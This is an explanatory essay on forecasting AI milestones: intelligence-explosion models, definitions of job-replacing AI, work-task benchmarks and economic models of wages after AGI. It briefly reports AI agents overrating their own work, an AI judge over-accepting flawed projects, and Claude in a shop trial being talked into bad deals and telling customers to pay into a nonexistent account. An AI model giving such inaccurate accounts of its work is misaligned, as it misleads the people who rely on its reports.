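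But r is unlikely to stay constant, because some improvements have limits. Code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process it is good at and then stalls until it can improve the others.

Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. If r started at 1.2, it would drop below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit, and progress would slow from then on. They put the limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI able to automate research. They assume that training such an AI would take about 10^28 computing operations, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24, so software could improve 10,000-fold just by matching human learning efficiency. The rest of the distance depends on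 guesses about how far human learning falls short of the ideal, and they call the result a massive remaining uncertainty.

### Forethought's forecast and the replies

Davidson and Houlden combined these estimates in a simulation. It starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but they expect software progress to speed up only about eightfold at first, because of duplicated work and limited compute. The initial speed-up could be anywhere from 2 to 32 times. They hold compute constant and assume that nobody pauses the work for safety checks.

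| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| More than 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for only half of recent progress, so compressing those three years of progress into one would need about six years' worth of software improvements. On their forecast, an intelligence explosion would probably be fast by the standards of the past decade, but in most runs of the model it is much slower than the transitions within days or weeks that some earlier writers thought possible. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

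Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion could last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, while Davidson and Houlden expect at least several. Both sides accept that AI could speed up its own development for a while, so they disagree mainly about when limited compute and harder ideas would stop it. Ho and Whitfill think the best way to find out is to run better experiments rather than argue further from the existing data.

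Even a long explosion could be limited to a few kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than in AI's abilities as a whole. AI could then become much better at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at jobs where success is hard to measure or good data is scarce. Anyone who forecasts that AI will move far beyond human ability therefore needs a separate reason to think that research skill will carry over to other fields.

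### CSET's four pictures

CSET's workshop distinguished four ways automated research might unfold. In an **explosion**, AI does a growing share of the work and raises productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, overcoming each bottleneck soon after reaching it. In a **fizzle**, automation advances in the same way but yields too little new science to keep the loop going, as when r is below 1. Under **Amdahl's law**, some tasks resist automation, so people continue to set the pace. In an **expanding pie**, AI takes over existing tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work, so research may become very fast while still needing people.

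Good and the AI Futures Project come closest to the first picture. Davidson and Houlden's typical simulation begins as an explosion and ends as a fizzle, and Erdil and Barnett would expect the fizzle much sooner. Anthropic said in 2026 that it was probably heading for a future in which AI does most of the development while people choose directions and judge results. That future resembles the Amdahl picture.

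Toner and colleagues adapted their drawings of the Amdahl and expanding-pie pictures from Sayash Kapoor, who had used them to contrast the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* with "AI as normal technology", the view he shares with Arvind Narayanan. Both pictures are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about unlimited self-improvement, and the expanding pie also fits their argument that workers move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Anthropic's staff did move from writing code to reviewing it, but Claude now reviews code too. The argument holds only if new human tasks appear at least as fast as AI learns the old ones, which is not guaranteed.

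CSET expects evidence to do little to settle the question in advance, because each side can interpret the same evidence to fit its own view. When it held the workshop in July 2025, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame clumsy software tools. GPT-6 Astra's computer skills now make that obstacle look temporary, but sceptics can point to others. When AI automates more of the research, optimists see a growing capacity to automate the rest. Sceptics answer that AI is taking over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and that rapid progress on those only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

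Some measurements would be harder to explain away. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast AI's efficiency is growing would alone remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. A trial that varied labour and compute would directly test the most important objection. To check for the expanding pie, CSET suggests watching whether researchers keep taking on new kinds of work that are hard to automate. These measurements require information that AI companies mostly keep to themselves.

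### What the milestone has to include

Automating coding alone wouldn't be enough to set off an intelligence explosion. If coding takes up half of research time, making it instantaneous only doubles the pace of research, and better coding can't speed it up any further. An Automated Coder could still be an early sign of an explosion if AI with that much skill soon learned to choose experiments too, as it does in the AI Futures Model. But that is a further prediction, and a forecaster who relies on it should justify it.

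Full automation does close the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Cotra's 25% test captures the important condition, which is that no essential research task still requires people. A company that kept three-quarters of its pace for years after its staff left would meet that condition, provided that it wasn't relying on its rivals' ideas. Its effective workforce could then grow as its software improved, as the formula for r assumes. Tadepalli's model shows that an explosion might begin somewhat earlier, while people still do a small and rapidly shrinking share of the work. Weaker milestones, such as OpenAI's research intern, leave too much of the work to people for the argument to apply.

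If r is above 1 with compute held fixed, automating the research done at a computer is enough to cause a software explosion, even if AI can't make its own chips. If experiments and researchers are strong complements, that explosion can't happen, and progress will depend on how quickly companies get more compute. They can buy it with revenue from better AI, and the world's stock of AI chips already grows about 3.3-fold a year. But for the acceleration to sustain itself, chip production would have to speed up as AI improved, which would eventually require automating factories as well as laboratories. Forecasters who expect an explosion from software alone should therefore name full automation of AI R&D as their milestone and explain why they think r will stay above 1 when compute stops growing.

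## What it means for AI to be able to take over most jobs

AI that automated its own research might still be a poor accountant or nurse, so forecasts about jobs need their own milestone. In *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, Steve Newman, who writes for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, suggests asking whether AI is more adaptable than people. Earlier machines took over particular kinds of work, and the people they displaced moved to jobs that nobody had automated yet. Newman thinks AI may become the first technology to adapt better than people do. It "could be retraining faster than people can", and the new jobs would then go to AI too.

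### A race to learn new work

Newman compares this threshold to the one that decides whether a disease spreads. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, the disease dies out, but at 1.1 it can spread through a population. Retraining has a similar tipping point. Suppose, for illustration, that a new kind of job appears and a displaced worker needs a year to learn it. If AI takes six years to learn the same job, the worker gets five years of employment. If AI takes two years, the worker gets only one, and if it takes less than a year, the job is gone before the worker can start.

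A list of automated tasks doesn't show how quickly an AI system can learn new ones. Two systems might both be able to do 80% of today's office tasks, but one would take six years to learn the next new task and the other a month. The list also goes out of date, because employers create new tasks as machines take over the old ones.

The race also depends on whether AI improves at many kinds of work at once. If it advanced in sudden jumps, each affecting a few tasks, people could keep moving to work that the last jump had missed. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for such jumps in more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering AI's performance on over 6,000 work tasks, and found little sign of them. AI mostly improved continuously and across a broad range of tasks, so someone who leaves one text-based task for another may find AI improving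 there too. The study covered only text-based tasks that language models could attempt, so it doesn't show whether plumbing or childcare would be safer.

### Other ways to define the milestone

To count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, AI must outperform people at "most economically valuable work". The charter sets no limit on price, so a system that did a bookkeeper's job slightly better for $5,000 an hour would count as outperforming the bookkeeper.

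The "drop-in remote worker" is a narrower idea because it leaves out physical work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase in 2024. It describes an AI agent that could join a company like a new remote employee, get to know its software and staff, and then work on a project alone for weeks.

Katja Grace and colleagues have asked AI researchers to forecast two stricter milestones. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour arrives when they can do the same for every occupation. Grace and colleagues tell respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to judge what is feasible rather than what employers have adopted. In their 2023 survey, respondents expected full automation of labour to come decades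 after high-level machine intelligence, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Respondents may have thought a job involves more than its tasks, or they may have been inconsistent. In either case, a forecast can depend heavily on which milestone the question uses.

An economist would look instead at the employer's decision. In this sense, AI is substitutable if it can take over most jobs, including new ones, at a cost and quality that make employers indifferent between using it and hiring a person. The elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour would then be very high, so a small difference in price would determine which one employers chose.

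| Definition | Does it cover physical work? | Must AI be cheaper, or merely able? | Do law and customer preference count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, since much valuable work is physical | Able | The charter doesn't specify |
| Drop-in remote worker | No | Able | Not explicitly |
| High-level machine intelligence | Yes, every task | Better and cheaper | No |
| Full automation of labour | Yes, every occupation | Better and cheaper | No |
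| Substitutable AI | Yes, as far as "most jobs" includes it | Cheap enough that employers don't mind which they hire | Yes |

Law and customer preference count towards substitutability because they affect hiring. If the law requires a licensed pharmacist to check each prescription, or parents refuse to leave a toddler with a robot, an employer can't be indifferent between the AI and a person, however capable the AI is. A legislature could therefore bring the milestone forward or push it back without any change in the technology. Forecasters should accept this drawback if they want to predict what happens to workers, but Grace's definitions are better for tracking what AI can do.

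In February 2026, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv proposed a milestone called superhuman adaptable intelligence in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They define it as AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

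Goldfeder and colleagues avoid the word "general" because they don't think even people are general. Evolution prepared people for a narrow range of tasks, and even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, plays poorly compared with a chess program that isn't particularly hard to write. Demis Hassabis has replied that brains are extremely general, since they could in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with limited time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For the same reason, they expect specialised AI to do better than general AI, with separate systems for tasks such as protein folding and laundry.

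Employers would have little reason to care whether the work was done by one general system or several specialised ones, because they could use either just as easily. The difference would matter in the race to learn new jobs, however, because if each job needed its own AI, the months developers spent building it would count as part of AI's learning time.

The milestone of superhuman adaptable intelligence has no threshold, because its definition doesn't specify how fast AI must adapt or which tasks are useful. Newman's comparison sets a speed by requiring AI to learn a job sooner than a displaced person could.

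### What adaptability requires

One requirement is sample efficiency, or how little data or practice a system needs to learn a new task. ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games with no instructions, tests this by counting a player's actions. ARC Prize found that in spring 2026 the best models often worked out what a single action did but drew the wrong general rule from it, or mistook the game for one from their training. By September, GPT-6 Astra was finishing levels in about half as many actions as the median person, at least when the test software preserved its hidden reasoning.

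That run had a substantial computing cost, according to R&D World. Astra needed less practice because it did more thinking, which suits jobs where each mistake made while learning spoils an order or annoys a customer. But a game shows the result of each move immediately, while a new manager may wait a year to learn whether a hiring decision was right. Few tests of AI include feedback that slow.

Learning on the job is harder for today's models because their weights, the numbers adjusted during training, normally stay fixed after release. An agent that misreads a supplier's invoices on Monday will do so again on Tuesday unless its instructions or notes prevent it. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that agents lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. Cotra used these gaps to explain why agents beat experts at one-off tasks but did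 worse on long, open-ended projects.

One way around this is for agents to keep notes. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. A new employee similarly has to practise a little and then cope with variations. Comparing the models' scores with those of models that had not practised would show how much they learned from practice.

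Memory is closely related. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window filled up during a long job, OpenAI's coding agent Codex used to compress everything into a summary, which could lose details such as why an earlier repair had failed. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature that keeps notes from one window to the next and lets the model search earlier windows. Memory made a large difference to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score when the test software preserved the model's earlier reasoning. But a game requires much less memory than a job, where an employee draws on years of experience with the same colleagues and customers.

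The last requirement is coping with messy tasks, where the instructions are incomplete and most of the available information is irrelevant. AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test, gives models simulated projects that span several weeks and thousands of files. Astra scored about 90 points higher on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are based on comparisons between models, so they show progress but not how far the models are from a competent consultant. Messy tasks also require knowing when to ask for help. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, tests whether agents notice missing information and ask a well-aimed question about it. The best model scored about 80% and Astra 65%.

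### Does it matter whether AI learns or developers replace it?

A reader of Newman's article objected that adaptability "doesn't seem to be the way AI is improving". The reader's father wanted to transcribe a large number of handwritten documents. GPT-4o produced gibberish, and he couldn't have taught it to do better however hard he tried. A later model, Gemini 3, could do the job. On this view, AI doesn't retrain at all, and its users wait for a new version.

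If each new AI model could do the jobs that had appeared since the last release, the AI industry would adapt to new jobs faster than displaced workers could retrain for them, even if no single model learned anything after its release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 in mid-November, about two months apart, and few people can learn a new profession that fast.

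But developers can train a model only on work they know about and have data for. The reader suspected that progress would stall on tasks where data is scarce or unreliable, such as medical ones. Employees also learn much that is specific to one firm, such as which customers pay late or which machine needs regular restarts. No developer will train a new model on that, so AI would have to learn it at work.

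New releases can also improve a model's ability to learn. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's models went from under 1% to over 60% within months, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports 7.78% for the model in between. Each gain came from a new model, which fits the objection, but the new models were better at working out unfamiliar games. The objection therefore describes how AI has improved so far but doesn't show that adaptable AI is far away.

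### Tests based on paid work

Researchers have tried to measure how much paid work AI can do by giving it assignments that professionals have done. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quotation for a client. Other experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide which is better, or call it a tie.

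Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons when OpenAI introduced the test in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports that GPT‑5.5 had reached 84.9% by spring 2026.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs collected from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans, musical arrangements and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours, though a few long projects raise the average to nearly 29 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate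 is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in 2025. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs has since ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25% and Astra second with 20.83%, a difference of one project.

Some of the rise came from better test conditions. The first agents had an hour and a budget of $30 per project. By July they had up to 24 hours, at least $50, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts. However, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software. Better models probably explain most of the later progress.

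The scores also fall short of what an employer would need. Suppose a client spends $50 on an AI attempt at a $200 project and hires a freelancer if the attempt fails. The AI has to succeed more than 25% of the time for the client to save money, and more often still to make up for the time the client spends checking its work. At a success rate of 21%, hiring the freelancer from the start would be cheaper. For a $600 project, any success rate above about 8% would cover the cost of the attempt. AI can therefore be worth trying on expensive projects long before it can substitute for human workers.

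### Why AI can pass the tasks and fail the projects

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 6.25% of the Remote Labor Index projects. A third test, APEX-Agents, uses tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, with the relevant files mixed in with irrelevant ones.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
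| Typical work | Research and writing | Finance, consulting and law | Design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files the agent gets | Only relevant ones | Many irrelevant ones | Only relevant ones |
| Who judges the result | Experts | An AI, using a checklist | Trained evaluators |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The Center for AI Safety's results contradict the obvious explanation for the gap, that longer projects offer more chances to fail. Agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. The explanation does happen to match GPT-5.5's two scores, since an agent that gets each of 17 independent parts right 85% of the time gets all 17 right only about 6% of the time. Length can't explain the APEX-Agents scores either, because its tasks are the shortest of the three. Those tasks were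 deliberately made hard for AI, which may account for part of the difference.

A better explanation is that lacking one required skill is enough to ruin a whole project. AI's abilities are uneven, and the freelance projects involve many of its weak ones, such as judging images and operating design software. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to be based on was malformed. In another, Fable 5 produced a much better engagement ring than earlier models had, but the prongs were too crude for any jeweller to accept. AI still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing a piece of music, yet it can do coding in minutes that would take a person hours. On Scale Labs' test of long software tasks in public code, Claude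 Opus 5 scored 99.4%.

The Center for AI Safety also found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, which is why it added the critic. When it tried using an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. Judging a 3D model properly means opening it in the right program and looking around, and the judge was no better at that than the agents. An employer would therefore have to pay for a supervisor to check the agents' work.

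An AI could get perfect scores on all three tests and still not be a drop-in remote worker. Each test gives an agent one set of instructions and accepts one result, so the agent has no chance to discover that the client wants something different from what the brief describes. The Remote Labor Index excludes customer service, tutoring and other work that involves dealing with clients directly, along with work whose success takes a long time to judge. Brand and Burnham expect AI with very high scores to change jobs as coding agents changed programming, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

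Experienced workers notice the same gap. In spring 2026 Anthropic asked about 9,700 regular Claude users how much of their work AI could do by itself. Those with at least 15 years' experience gave a figure about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. Respondents most often named work that depends on judgement and on knowing the context as something AI would never be able to do. Yet more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The sample leans heavily towards programmers and managers, and workers have an interest in believing that their experience is hard to replace.

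### Letting an agent run a business

Running a business tests several things the Remote Labor Index leaves out. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

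The hard part for Claude was keeping track of costs for weeks while customers, some of them mischievous, tried to get a better deal. None of these decisions would be hard for it as an exam question. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools for tracking stock and costs mostly stopped making losses, though staff could still persuade them to agree to bad deals. A shop is an appealing test because profit is easy to measure and hard to fake, but profit also depends on the shop's location, its customers and how much help people give behind the scenes. A single trial is therefore weak evidence of whether AI could run businesses in general.

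These trials don't test Newman's threshold directly, because they measure how well AI does a job, not how quickly it learns one. A direct test would use jobs that appeared after the model's training ended. AI agents and people new to the work would get the same introduction, the same colleagues to ask and the same number of real customers. The researchers would compare how long each group took to reach the standard of an experienced worker, and at what cost. They would need to repeat the test with each generation of models and with many kinds of work, because if AI learned bookkeeping in a day but could never learn nursing, displaced bookkeepers could still move into nursing.

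## Whether such AI would cause lasting mass job loss

Displaced bookkeepers can earn a living as long as there is other work for them to learn. So far there always has been, even though machines have taken over most of the farm and factory work that people once did. Economists have a good explanation for this, but it relies on an assumption that would no longer hold if AI were sufficiently adaptable.

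### Why machines have not ended employment

The explanation comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2019 task model, which treats production as a collection of tasks, each done by people or machines. As Gans describes the model in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, machines displace people from some tasks but also make production cheaper, so firms may sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks. Innovation also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

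Suppose employers want 100 hours of human work and machines take over 40 of them. Lower prices raise sales by a quarter, so the remaining 60 hours become 75. If new tasks add another 25, employers again want 100 hours. If machines take the new tasks too, only 75 hours are left, and after five such rounds employers would want about 24 hours of human work at the old wage.

Adaptable AI would therefore remove reinstatement. Higher productivity would still raise sales, which helps workers as long as some of the extra work needs people. But if AI could do every task, rising sales would create no jobs that only people could fill.

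Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that a new job is usually a new combination of old elementary tasks, so AI that had mastered all the elementary tasks could do new jobs as soon as they appeared. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what output one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before language models existed. Korinek and Suh may underestimate how much a job depends on knowing a particular firm or customer, which AI would still have to learn.

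### Jobs, wages and labour's share of income

Forecasts of "mass job loss" often run together several outcomes. This table shows an invented economy of 100 workers.

| | People employed | Average yearly wage | Total output | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | $60,000 | $9 million | 67% |
| Jobs disappear | 50 | $60,000 | $9 million | 33% |
| Wages fall | 100 | $20,000 | $9 million | 22% |
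| Only labour's share shrinks | 100 | $70,000 | $90 million | 8% |

In the last row, labour's share of income is lowest, but workers earn more than they do today. Almost all the new income goes to the owners of machines. That may be unfair or politically dangerous, but it isn't unemployment. Restrepo notes that labour's share of US income has declined notably over the past 40 years, and mass unemployment has not followed.

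Wages and employment can also move in opposite directions within one occupation. Gans describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on whether automation removes the expert or the routine part of a job. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining problem-solving requires more expertise, so wages can rise while fewer people qualify. If software takes over the hardest part instead, more people can do the job, and employment may rise while wages fall.

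Falling wages can turn into job losses. If an hour of someone's work becomes worth $4 and the minimum wage is $10, no employer has a reason to hire them. Some people may also refuse to work for $4, or be unable to live on it. The main economic models of AGI leave out this effect. Korinek and Suh's model and Restrepo's both assume that wages adjust until everyone has work, so they can predict a collapse in pay but not in employment.

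### The wage ceiling

Suppose $2 of compute can do an hour of work that now pays $30. An employer saves $28 an hour by switching, so people who want to keep the work have to accept less. As long as employers can buy more compute at that price, the wage can't stay far above $2.

If compute is scarce, however, the same chip time might be worth $50 for designing drugs. Its price would then rise to about $50, and a worker paid $30 would be cheaper than the AI. The ceiling therefore depends on the market price of compute rather than the cost of supplying it. But selling chip time for $50 when it costs $2 to supply is very profitable, so companies would build more data centres and the price would start to fall. The worker would keep this advantage only while demand for compute outruns supply.

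In Restrepo's model, the long-run ceiling for each skill is

wage ceiling = value of one unit of compute × units of compute needed to do the same work

The second factor varies between jobs. Anthropic found that Claude tends to process more text in conversations about better-paid work. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks used around 2.5 times as many tokens (the units in which models process text). If this pattern held for full automation, better-paid workers would have higher ceilings. But the relationship is noisy. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. People also stayed involved in most of this work, so the figures don't measure the cost of replacing them.

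Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how long compute might stay scarce. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10^21, equal to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from then on, as the stock of AI chips has recently, it would match the brains of eight billion people between about 2032 and 2036. This isn't a forecast of wages, because AI might need far more or far less compute than a brain to do the same job, but it suggests that scarce compute could protect workers for years, though not permanently.

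### Does comparative advantage guarantee work for people?

Some economists expect people to keep working even if AI is better at everything. They rely on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, that two countries can gain from trade even if one of them produces every good more efficiently. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a common version that compares people to ants. A vastly superior AI might still trade with ants, because it would have better uses for its time than some of the work they could do.

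Suppose a chip can handle 50 customer calls in an hour or do research worth $100. Using the chip for calls means giving up $100 of research, or $2 per call. A person who handles five calls an hour therefore saves $10 of chip time and can earn up to $10 an hour. If chips become so plentiful that another hour of research is worth only $5, a call costs 10 cents of chip time, and the person can earn at most 50 cents an hour. People still have a comparative advantage in answering calls, but the work pays too little to live on.

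Restrepo also explains why AI wouldn't leave whole areas of essential work to people. If people handled all the calls while AI did all the research, the amount of research would grow with compute, but the number of calls would not. Calls would become so valuable that AI would start handling them too. A big enough trading partner can produce both goods and set their relative price, and an economy of AI systems would eventually be that big. People might keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as crafts or hospitality, but only at wages below the cost of the compute needed to do the same work.

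The argument also assumes that employing people adds no costs of its own. In the example above, the person would not be worth hiring if managing and insuring them cost more than 50 cents an hour. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps and allows AI to do several in a row. It shows that comparative advantage can then fail to determine who does what. If every handover takes time, a firm may let AI do a step that a person does better, because AI already does the steps before and after it.

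### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh rank elementary tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more complex tasks. Wages depend mainly on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity, and on how fast machines reach it.

| Scenario | What machines take over | Simulated wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
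| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, leaving an endless supply of harder tasks | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages can collapse early because workers crowd into the tasks that machines can't do. At first they gain, because abundant machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Once there are too few such tasks to occupy everyone, some people have to do work that machines can also do. Workers in the model can change tasks freely, so everyone's pay falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work. Investment in more machines can delay or reverse the collapse by making labour scarce again, as in the last scenario.

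The outcome can therefore depend on the pace of automation, even if people never run out of tasks. With the values Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, their formulas give long-run wage growth of 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks annually. Wage growth peaks at 18% if machines take over 9% of those tasks each year, and falls to 6% if they take over 15%. If they take over more than 18%, investment can't keep up with automation and wages collapse.

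With the same values, a collapse in this model means that wages fall by about 64% from their starting level, not to zero. Pay then stagnates while the economy grows by 18% a year in the AGI scenarios. Korinek and Suh also consider changes to the model that would alter this result. If machines also automate research, the resulting technology raises the return to labour along with everything else. If production depends on something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages do worse. When a tenth of income goes to minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual.

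These are illustrations rather than forecasts. They assume a pace of automation and a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the machines. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of "superstars" earns more and more while most people's labour loses its value.

### Why Restrepo finds that wages rise

Restrepo seemingly concludes the opposite, that AGI leaves total wages at least as high as before. He imagines a group of workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing what they did before. Since they could always do this, he argues, they must earn at least as much in competitive markets outside the zone. But this argument holds only if labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If workers also need land or minerals, the AGI economy might make those too expensive for them.

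The two models also assume different starting economies. In Restrepo's proof, the economy before AGI uses no compute, so people produce everything by labour alone. Korinek and Suh start with workers who have plenty of machines. When wages collapse in their model, they fall to exactly what people would produce without any machines. Restrepo's guarantee is therefore compatible with a large fall from today's wages, which already depend heavily on machines. He expects that even if wages fell, the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but this wouldn't help workers who own only their labour.

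Restrepo adds that if AI can do a job long before there is enough compute to use it widely, pay adjusts gradually and total wages rise throughout. But if compute is already plentiful when developers work out how to automate a job, firms adopt the AI at once and pay can drop suddenly. Workers whose last remaining task is automated always lose in this second case, because the scarcity of their skill had been raising their pay. In both cases, labour's share of income eventually approaches zero.

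### Jobs made of complementary tasks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful in May 2026, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Gans explains that if a lawyer's work on each case falls from ten hours to one, the same number of lawyers can stay employed only if clients bring ten times as many cases. Lower prices might raise demand that much for legal advice, but probably not for funerals.

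Better quality can help as well. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that nobody wants a drummer who is mostly on the beat. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), named after a 1993 economic model by Michael Kremer, describes jobs like this, where the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time to do the others well.

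For example, suppose a worker divides 40 hours equally among four tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. A machine takes over two of the tasks and does them as well as the worker did. The worker now spends 20 hours on each of the other two, doubling their quality, so the result is worth four times as much. This job would be rated half automated on an index that counted tasks, although the worker has become more valuable. Real jobs rarely improve this much, because the second ten hours spent on a task usually add less than the first.

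Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indexes of this kind overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) took their paper as a sign that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. That conclusion is too strong, because the paper finds that wages can rise when automation is *partial* and some essential tasks still need people. If a machine learned to do the last two tasks as well as a fully focused worker, the worker would add nothing. Gans says that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible option for employers.

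### Work that people want people to do

Some customers will pay extra for a human priest, waiter or musician. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of it can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. These jobs might not need to be a large part of the economy. Korinek and Suh assume that labour initially receives 66% of income. If the economy grew tenfold, total wages would be the same as before if 6.6% of income went to human work.

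Restrepo doubts that the preference for people would survive if AI were good enough. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for work where the person is part of what the customer is buying. People still watch human chess players, for example, although computers play far better. But very few people make a living from chess, and it is unclear whether spending on all such work would grow enough to employ everyone who lost a job elsewhere.

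### Legal barriers

Laws that reserve work for people, such as those requiring a pharmacist to check each prescription, protect that work regardless of what AI can do. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can bring workers significant gains when AGI is near, but that it gives up a growing share of output. The temptation to repeal the rules would also grow.

*Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* accepts that laws and concern about jobs will delay AI, but only "for a while". Newman imagines robots building an industry on the asteroid Ceres in 2055, where there are no permits to obtain or jobs to protect. This shows how production could escape national rules, but not that pharmacists would lose their work. Laws can protect services that customers have to use locally much more easily than goods or software that face competition from abroad.

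### Slow adoption

Firms often take years to make good use of a new technology. The Banque de France, the French central bank, surveyed about 7,000 firms on generative AI in early 2026. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used it, mainly in support functions such as administration. Only 31% of the firms using it had seen productivity gains. However, firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment within three years.

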